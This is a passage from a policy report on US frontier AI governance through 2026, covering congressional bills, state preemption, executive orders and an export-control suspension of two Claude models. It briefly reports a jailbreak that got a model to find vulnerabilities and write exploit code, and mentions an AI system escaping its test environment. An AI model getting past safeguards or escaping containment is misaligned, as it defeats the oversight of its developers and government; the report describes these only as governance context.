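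Leicht's essay argued that AI development has gone unusually well so far and that a pause would put this at risk. In a section-by-section response, the critic said Leicht was treating a pause as if it would replace the current path of AI development with one picked at random, when its purpose is to gain time to improve the current one. Leicht conceded that he had not developed the point well. He argued that a pause would wreck the investment that supports today's industry, but that determined groups would look for other ways to build advanced AI, perhaps ones designed to escape notice, because everyone now knows it is feasible. The critic is right about the purpose of a pause, but whether it would have the effect Leicht fears is an open empirical question.

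The critic also places little value on the advantages Leicht wants to protect. The critic argues that competition between several companies drives the race, and that democratic control of the supply chain hardly matters if the race ends in human extinction. This argument is effective against Leicht because he said he was writing for people most worried about catastrophe but relied on premises that many of them reject, though it will not persuade readers who think extinction is unlikely.

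Leicht expected moderates to reject a pause. The critic replied that Leicht was assuming a stable political climate, when AI was gaining importance with voters faster than any other issue, according to the polling firm Blue Rose Research. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions in either direction, though voters can care a great deal about AI without wanting a pause. The critic also argued that a policy should be judged by whether it solves the problem, not by whether it becomes law. That may be the right measure, but a policy has to become law before it can solve the problem.

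Leicht's main fear was that an angry coalition would pass a pause in the United States alone. The critic expected national security officials to resist this strongly, and the president either to veto it or to negotiate an international pause instead. Leicht found this far too convenient, because the officials would have to be strong enough to delay a popular measure for months or years while diplomats worked on a treaty, yet unable or unwilling to defeat it. He also doubted the veto, since he couldn't see how a campaign would convince 60 senators but not a president who responds to the same political demands.

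Leicht's claim is doubtful, though if true it would encourage anyone who wants regulation, because winning over the Senate would mean winning over the president too. In 2015, 62 senators voted to approve the Keystone XL oil pipeline, but President Obama vetoed the bill and the Senate failed to override him. A majority party that is a few seats short of 60 needs only a few senators from the other side, and they could easily vote for a bill that the president still opposes. Leicht's claim is more plausible for a bill that divides both parties, because then the president's own supporters are pushing for it. The veto would also be useless as a filter for bad laws if the president used it on good ones as well.

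The critic thought it oddly specific to fear that safety advocates would have enough power to popularise a pause but too little to shape it. The data-center bill that prompted Leicht's essay already bans chip exports to countries without comparable protections, the provision he expected a coalition to drop. Judging by Yudkowsky's anecdote, advocates may have helped to put it there. Leicht could reply that provisions tend to disappear during bargaining, well after a bill is introduced. He agrees that an anti-AI movement is coming whatever safety advocates do, but he objects to their joining it because he thinks they could discredit their own cause much more easily than steer such a large movement.

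Another argument in the exchange was that a pause is so much to ask that it would pass only if people broadly understood the danger, in which case they would insist on an international one. But whether it would need such broad understanding is in dispute, since Leicht expects many of the votes to come from people angry about jobs, the environment or big tech, who could be satisfied with a domestic ban on data centers.

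### Where the two sides disagree

Optimists don't have to win every argument, because some policies, such as disclosure rules, require much less political agreement than a worldwide ban. Optimists and pessimists disagree on five questions.

1. Can Congress pass a binding rule for frontier AI? Pessimists point to the many places where a bill can die, and optimists to state laws and the possibility of a policy window.
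2. Is executive action enough, and does it last? A president can move very fast, as the order against Claude showed. But Biden's reporting rule did not survive a change of president.
3. Do money or voters prevail? Olson's argument favours a few rich companies while the public isn't paying attention. Kokotajlo and Leicht's critic both expect the public to pay much more attention.
4. Does rivalry with China rule out regulation at home? Pessimists say that China would use any American delay to catch up. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing the United States would slow China too.
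5. Can the two governments agree on anything that binds them? Bourgon and Friedman both think they could start with narrow commitments. Bourgon hopes these would lead to real limits on development within a few years, while Friedman doubts that a shared fear of AI would settle who gives up what.

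## What Congress has tried, and its fight with the states over AI law

Congress has been discussing frontier AI since 2023, but by early December 2026 it had not passed a binding safety rule for the companies that build it. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a short outline for a law. The outline, which did not become law, would have required companies building sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent body with the power to audit them. Because that body could have blocked a model by refusing a licence, the outline went almost as far as any measure short of a pause.

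More detailed bills followed. A 2024 bill in Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and companies that rent out computing power. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in the Senate, which would have made developers submit advanced systems to federal testing. Neither bill has become law. Senators cast a decisive vote on only one frontier AI question, whether to stop the states from regulating it.

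### The moratorium on state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large tax and spending package. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but let them keep applying general laws that treat AI like anything else. It included no federal safety rule to replace the state laws.

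The moratorium's supporters put it in a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so it could have passed without any Democratic votes. Reconciliation bills have to concern the budget, so the Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, then abandoned it and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counts the vote among a run of setbacks for the industry.

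The margin exaggerates how much senators liked state AI laws. Once the compromise had collapsed, the moratorium was going to lose, and its supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it. Cruz himself voted to remove it. But conditions for passing it had been about as good as they could get. Republicans held both chambers and the presidency, much of the industry wanted the moratorium, and it did not need 60 votes. Its defeat is therefore strong evidence of a political obstacle to banning regulation, rather than to regulation itself.

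The White House and its allies next tried to pass preemption as part of the annual defence bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). By March 2026 they hoped to add it to a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Each time, they wanted a popular or must-pass bill to carry a provision that had trouble passing alone.

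### The December 2025 order

President Trump also tried to bypass Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, a state with "onerous" AI laws would also lose its share of any money left in BEAD, a $42.5 billion federal program for high-speed internet, after the networks had been paid for.

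None of this repeals a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has argued that a president has no authority to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows his objections through the year. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law either.

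But a threat can work without a court ruling. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's 2024 act. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based mainly on notice to consumers, and EPIC complained that many of the safety and testing requirements were gone. The federal pressure may not have been decisive, since Colorado's legislators had already postponed the act once, months before Trump's order.

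The clearest case is in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, wrote a bill on frontier models. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and allowed whistleblowers to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back. The letter is evidence that the White House opposed a fairly weak safety rule. It is less clear whether the White House objected to the duties themselves or to a state imposing them.

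Most states did not wait for Congress to act on AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. In 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three of these state laws deal directly with frontier AI. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It requires the published framework and incident reports, and protects employees who raise safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act has similar disclosure and reporting rules and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois added the yearly outside audit.

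California's record shows that one failed bill is weak evidence that later ones will fail. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, which seemed at the time to prove that the industry could stop any such law, but he signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 was weaker because it left out SB 1047's requirement to be able to shut a model down, but it still bound the same companies.

The three laws do not show that a legislature can beat a united industry. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, the journalist Rebecca Kern writes in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Kern thinks a federal bill modelled on them would therefore meet less resistance. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls the approach "reverse federalism", in which the states agree on a standard first and Congress adopts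 it later. Olson's theory of lobbying would predict roughly this outcome, with companies influencing the details of a rule rather than blocking it. Supporters can reasonably answer that a rule the companies accept still binds them, and that an auditor may find things the companies would rather keep private.

All three states also had Democratic governors and legislatures, and the Utah bill, the obvious Republican counterpart, failed. The three states are therefore limited evidence about a divided Congress. But Democrats took full control of six more states in the November 2026 elections, according to Lau and colleagues.

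The state laws also changed the bargaining in Washington. Before they passed, a company that disliked regulation could hope that Congress did nothing. Afterwards, if Congress did nothing, the company had to follow several sets of state rules, and the number grew each year. Companies now had a reason to want a federal law, provided it replaced the state ones, and advocates of safety rules now had state laws they could lose.

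### The June 2026 draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Obernolte is a computer engineer who chairs his party's policy committee in the House. Under the draft, developers would accept binding federal safety duties, and in exchange the states would give up some of their power over AI for three years.

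The main duties fell on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The draft used the same thresholds for such risk as the Illinois law, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The framework had to cover models that a company used only internally as well as those it sold. By the time it released a new model, the company would have to publish its risk assessments and what it had done in response. It would have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

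Outside auditors would check all this every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would license the auditors, which the draft called independent verification organisations. They would check whether a company was following its own framework, as the Illinois auditor will, and judge whether the framework was good enough, which no state requires. A company that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million a day, and both the US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue. Whistleblowers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

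In return, for three years no state could enforce a law aimed specifically at the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws on matters like privacy or civil rights would still apply. Broadband Breakfast reported that the transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years, but the official summary gives an expiry date only for preemption. If only preemption expired, the states would get their powers back while the federal duties continued. If everything expired together, Congress would have to renew both parts to keep the bargain in place.

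Preemption attracted most of the criticism. The draft would have overridden part of a state law on watermarking AI content, as well as California's rule that developers publish summaries of their training data, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Trahan's office described the three state frontier laws as "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it because he thought a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against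 it in Trahan's state.

On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to take preemption out of the draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They expected companies to use the clause in court against state laws it was meant to leave alone. In Congress, the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Chip Roy, one of the most conservative House Republicans, called federal preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

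### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

The draft covered so many subjects that, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Obernolte and Trahan divided it into 11 bills by committee jurisdiction. Most of the bills concerned research, education, the workforce and cybersecurity, and would not bind frontier developers. Saxena does not make clear whether the House Science Committee approved all 11 in July or only those in its jurisdiction.

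Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. They had spent seven weeks revising the draft to narrow the preemption and sharpen the audit and reporting rules, according to Capitol Releases. One of the Republicans, Erin Houchin of Indiana, said in a statement from Trahan's office that an AI system had escaped its developer's test environment that week, and that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

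The bill differs a good deal from the draft, and in most respects it is stronger.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | "Large": revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years. "Very large": above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditor every six months | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; for very large ones, also a licensed assessor that reports at least every six months |
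| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Power to stop a model | None | Commerce secretary can suspend development, release or internal use |
| State laws overridden | Any law aimed at AI model development | Rules for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| End date for preemption | After three years | None |
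| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in this bill |

The new size test covers a company that spends a lot on AI but doesn't sell much yet, which the draft could have missed. Preemption became much narrower, so California could keep its rule on training data, but it also became permanent. Under the July text, the three state frontier laws, which the official summary names as the targets of preemption, would not come back unless Congress changed the law. In December 2026 Fiefia was still criticising the three-year freeze in the June version because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

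The licensed assessments apply only to the very large developers. The assessor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records, then sends its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. The company has 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems, and the assessor has another seven to say whether that is enough. If the assessor thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Leicht's critic had asked what would happen if an audit found a system too dangerous, and the referral requirement is an answer, at least for an imminent danger.

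The bill is weaker against a danger that is serious but not imminent. It fines a company that doesn't respond to the assessor, but sets no specific penalty for one that responds and then ignores the advice. The standard is also loose. Mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $40 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes, even though few people would accept those odds from a chemical plant. Commerce Department rules and the assessors' own methods could make the test stricter.

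The strongest part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is its emergency power, which lets the commerce secretary issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if there isn't time. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, during which the company can have a hearing inside the department but can go to court only with a constitutional claim. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so willfully could mean ten years in prison. An order can halt a model's development, which goes beyond Europe's power to take a model off the market, but it applies to one developer at a time and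 is not a general pause.

The same section takes power away from the president. It would be the only lawful way for anyone in the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could sue over any other attempt. That might have covered the administration's use of export controls against a Claude model, depending on the reasons officials gave. Companies would benefit from having a procedure with deadlines and appeals instead of unpredictable orders.

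Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier risks. He likes that it licenses assessors and lets their methods develop instead of fixing technical standards in law. The bill's size thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending are less flexible, because the department may raise them but not lower them. If a small company learned to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

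### No floor vote, and a rewrite

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September. At the time, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, after which he might combine the pieces into one bill for a floor vote in December. Accounts from late November and early December mention no floor vote on the FRONTIER Act or any of the 11 bills. On 2 December, Keith described states as acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". Any bill still unfinished in January will lapse.

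By then Trahan was already working on a different version. On 19 November, two weeks after the election, she published an outline that replaced the bill's preemption with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. Federal officials could also order a company to correct inadequate safeguards, whereas the July bill gave them no option between advice and emergency measures. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report of further plans for disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

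One practical problem with a floor is that somebody has to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state might require faster incident reports but lighter audits than the federal law. If courts had to compare each state law with the federal one, companies could face years of uncertainty on top of the varied rules they already complain about. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, argues that preemption is only a means to a consistent national standard, which a floor does not guarantee. Butler responds that Congress should match the strongest state protections, so that states would have little reason to go further.

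Other Democrats want much stricter regulation. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies to operate under federal charters and renew them every ten years. Congress would have to approve the charter of any company worth $1 billion or more. Federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns, and a company could own AI systems or the computing infrastructure they run on, but not both. Her proposal goes well beyond the 2023 licensing outline and would need far more votes than a disclosure rule.

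### The votes from January 2027

Democrats will have at least 259 House seats, 41 more than they need to pass a bill. In the Senate they will have 56 votes, so they will need four of the 44 Republicans to reach 60. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 31 House Republicans (a little under one in five) and 11 Senate Republicans (one in four).

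Preemption affects both calculations. If a bill overrode stronger state laws and ten Democratic senators refused to support it for that reason, it would need 14 Republicans instead of four to reach 60 votes in the Senate. Trahan's floor would probably keep those Democrats' support. But the president would be more likely to veto it, because it would leave much of the state patchwork in place, and the White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace that patchwork. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate instead of four, and 31 in the House instead of none.

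Finding four Republican senators looks plausible. Hawley has sponsored stronger measures than the FRONTIER Act. On 9 November 2026 the existing Senate voted 73 to 25 to move ahead with an energy permitting bill that includes protections for electricity customers against the cost of data centers (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). A bill that speeds up construction offers Republicans much more than an audit rule does, so the vote shows only that subjects close to AI do not automatically split the Senate on party lines. Finding 31 House Republicans looks harder. Three sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and a new cross-party caucus on AI safety had just over two dozen members in total.

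Democrats could also attach safety rules to a defence or spending bill, the tactic that failed for preemption. Most such bills would still need 60 votes in the Senate, but it is much harder for a president to veto the defence budget than a separate AI law.

### What has actually blocked a federal law

The evidence that Congress opposes safety duties is weaker than its record suggests. None of the federal bills described here has had a floor vote on whether frontier developers should publish frameworks, report incidents or hire auditors. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said in September that he had not seen "a serious AI bill come to the floor yet". He thought both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. The law firm Crowell & Moring also finds that members of both parties support mandatory rules for frontier developers.

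The dispute over preemption is much better documented. Opposition to preemption defeated the 2025 moratorium, which contained no safety duties that could have drawn objections. Preemption also turned safety groups against a draft even though they partly approved of its safety duties, and it divided Trahan from House Democratic leaders, who were writing their own AI agenda for the election.

But preemption and opposition to safety rules are hard to separate, because preemption is partly what Republicans get in return for accepting the rules. If enough of them wanted audits for their own sake, Trahan would not have needed to offer them anything. Her rewrite will test whether Obernolte and the other Republican sponsors will support a bill that leaves stronger state laws alone. If they do, the dispute really was about preemption, and if they abandon the bill, their support for the duties was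 always conditional. Obernolte's delay in signing on suggests that his support is conditional, though he may simply want to see the text, or to hold out for better terms before his party loses the House.

Committee rivalry has slowed AI legislation but has not stopped any of it so far. Splitting the draft let the committees work in parallel, but the least controversial parts moved first while the safety rules waited for a hearing. The rivalry will continue under the Democrats. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a select committee on AI, which would put the subject under one panel. In November some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not said what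 he thinks of a joint committee.

A select committee on AI could create a group of members whose reputations depended on producing a law. It could also end up only holding hearings, since House select committees often cannot send bills to the floor and the existing committees would still have to agree. Zoe Lofgren, the likely chair of the Science Committee, told FedScoop in *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* that the committee's work on AI had always been bipartisan, but that politics might now make legislation harder. Lofgren opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, so not every Democratic chair will want the strongest bill.

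Lack of floor time is the hardest explanation to assess, because outsiders can't tell a full calendar from a Speaker's opposition. In September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, and there is no record of a vote since. A Speaker has few weeks to schedule many bills, but he also chooses which ones get time, and Johnson had already objected to government control of AI on the merits. A Speaker who dislikes a bill can leave it off the schedule without arguing against it or finding the votes to defeat it.

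From January, Johnson will no longer control that schedule, and Democrats will chair every committee the FRONTIER Act has to pass through. If a bill with moderate duties still gets no House vote in 2027, it will be hard to blame the Republican leadership or lack of time. If it passes the House but stalls in the Senate, the list of senators who vote against ending debate will be much better evidence of where the opposition lies than anything Congress has produced since 2023.

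## What presidents have done without Congress

While Congress argued over preemption, two presidents acted on frontier AI on their own. Joe Biden required developers to report their largest training runs. Donald Trump revoked that requirement, and seventeen months later his Commerce Department issued an export-control letter that took two leading models off the market for 18 days.

### Biden's reporting duty

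Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Most of its 36 pages instructed federal agencies, but one section required companies to report to the government. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to disclose the training run, the results of safety tests, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that let it work) and how the weights were protected from theft. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

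Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that presidents mostly use to put military orders ahead of civilian ones. The act also lets the government demand information about what American industry can supply for defence, and a company that refuses risks a fine or prison for its managers. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had begun using the act to compel reports from AI developers. Critics objected that Congress had passed it to equip the armed forces, not to supervise software companies.

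The reporting duty was a binding rule that required disclosure, and it lasted just under 15 months. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in a document that also cancelled dozens of Biden's other actions. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

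A weaker part of Biden's policy survived. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI, kept the testing program and extended it to three more companies in May 2026. Government staff test those three companies' models in classified settings for national security risks, according to Machine Herald's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026). The program probably survived because it gives companies expert testing and a better relationship with Washington, and gives officials an early look at models with military uses.

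### The cancelled signing

By May 2026 the administration wanted more than these agreements, largely because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how good AI was becoming at hacking. Some officials had publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new drugs (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The draft order was milder, inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before anyone else outside the company got them.

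Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May, and the White House had invited leading AI executives to the ceremony. He called it off after a night of pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and his former AI adviser David Sacks, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he disliked "certain aspects" of the order (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He also said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

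Twelve days later, on 2 June, he signed a nearly identical order. The main change was a shorter review, cut from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The new order also added the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted.

This is good evidence for Mancur Olson's view of lobbying, since a few people with a lot at stake got a policy changed overnight. It also shows a weakness of executive action. A president can move quickly because nobody else has to agree, but that also means a lobbyist only has to persuade the president. The order survived, however. The May draft was already voluntary and ruled out licensing, so the executives only won a shorter review of models that companies did not have to submit.

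### What the June order does

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials.

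The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, it can give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get it early to strengthen their defences. The company and the government choose these partners together.

Biden and the states used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is public and easy to check but is a weak indicator of what a model can do. The NSA's test measures ability directly, but only at hacking, so it would not cover a model that was excellent at designing pathogens and poor at hacking. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

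The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this limit covers only the powers in that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought its "voluntarism" was a fiction. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under one of those other laws.

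### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter required it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown in Fortune shortly after midnight.

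The letter's legal authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department normally lists what it controls in public rules, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, telling that company alone that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment, and ignoring it can lead to heavy fines and prison. The department had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. It was also the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

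The letter applied to people inside the United States through a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. A Canadian engineer who handles Anthropic's model weights in San Francisco might well fall under the rule, but it is much less clear that an ordinary user does.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the legal basis was weak. Users get answers to their questions but never see the weights or the source code, and the department had said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology does not count as a release. The deemed-export rule also exempts finished programs, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them. That exemption weakens one reply the department might make, which is that foreigners can copy a model's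 abilities through distillation, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. A more basic problem is that the letter cited a regulation on military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from everywhere.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is less sceptical and finds the legal framework at least plausible. Some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. But Rozenshtein, a law professor, doubts that this would justify cutting off all foreign use. He points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law doesn't already cover it.

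A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, when the models had already been offline for eleven days. The letter had therefore taken effect before any court could rule on its legality.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The letter gave no specific reason. The government's concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards are supposed to prevent. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

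David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, gave the administration's side. He argued that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so anyone who gets past the guardrails has Mythos (quoted in Tsai 2026, *Export Control for Fable and Mythos*). He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly turned to export controls when it refused. He accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

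Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company had received only verbal evidence from the government. It argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

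Both sides had an interest in having their account believed. The government has published no technical assessment, so Anthropic's test results are the most specific evidence available. If the results are correct, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. But they do not show that the government was wrong to worry, because officials had seen one way around the safeguards on a model unusually good at hacking and could not know how many others there were.

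The two sides settled in just over two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) to block the technique. It reported that the classifier worked in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable was available again the next day. Lutnick said publicly that the two weeks had been spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

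Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic was already doing some of this, but a regulator would normally need a rule to get such commitments from a company. The administration got them while it was deciding whether to let Anthropic sell its best product.

So the US government can withdraw a frontier model within hours. This is the fourth of five steps on the scale from voluntary testing to a pause, and the executive branch took it without a vote when Congress had not taken the second. American politics therefore does not make such a measure impossible.

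But this was a single decision about one company, made without a published standard for what counts as too dangerous, a hearing, or a set process for restoring access to the model. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) blames the lack of a trusted process for judging models, which leaves officials with only blunt tools when a concern comes up. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the settlement but warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

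### Motive, central control and enforcement

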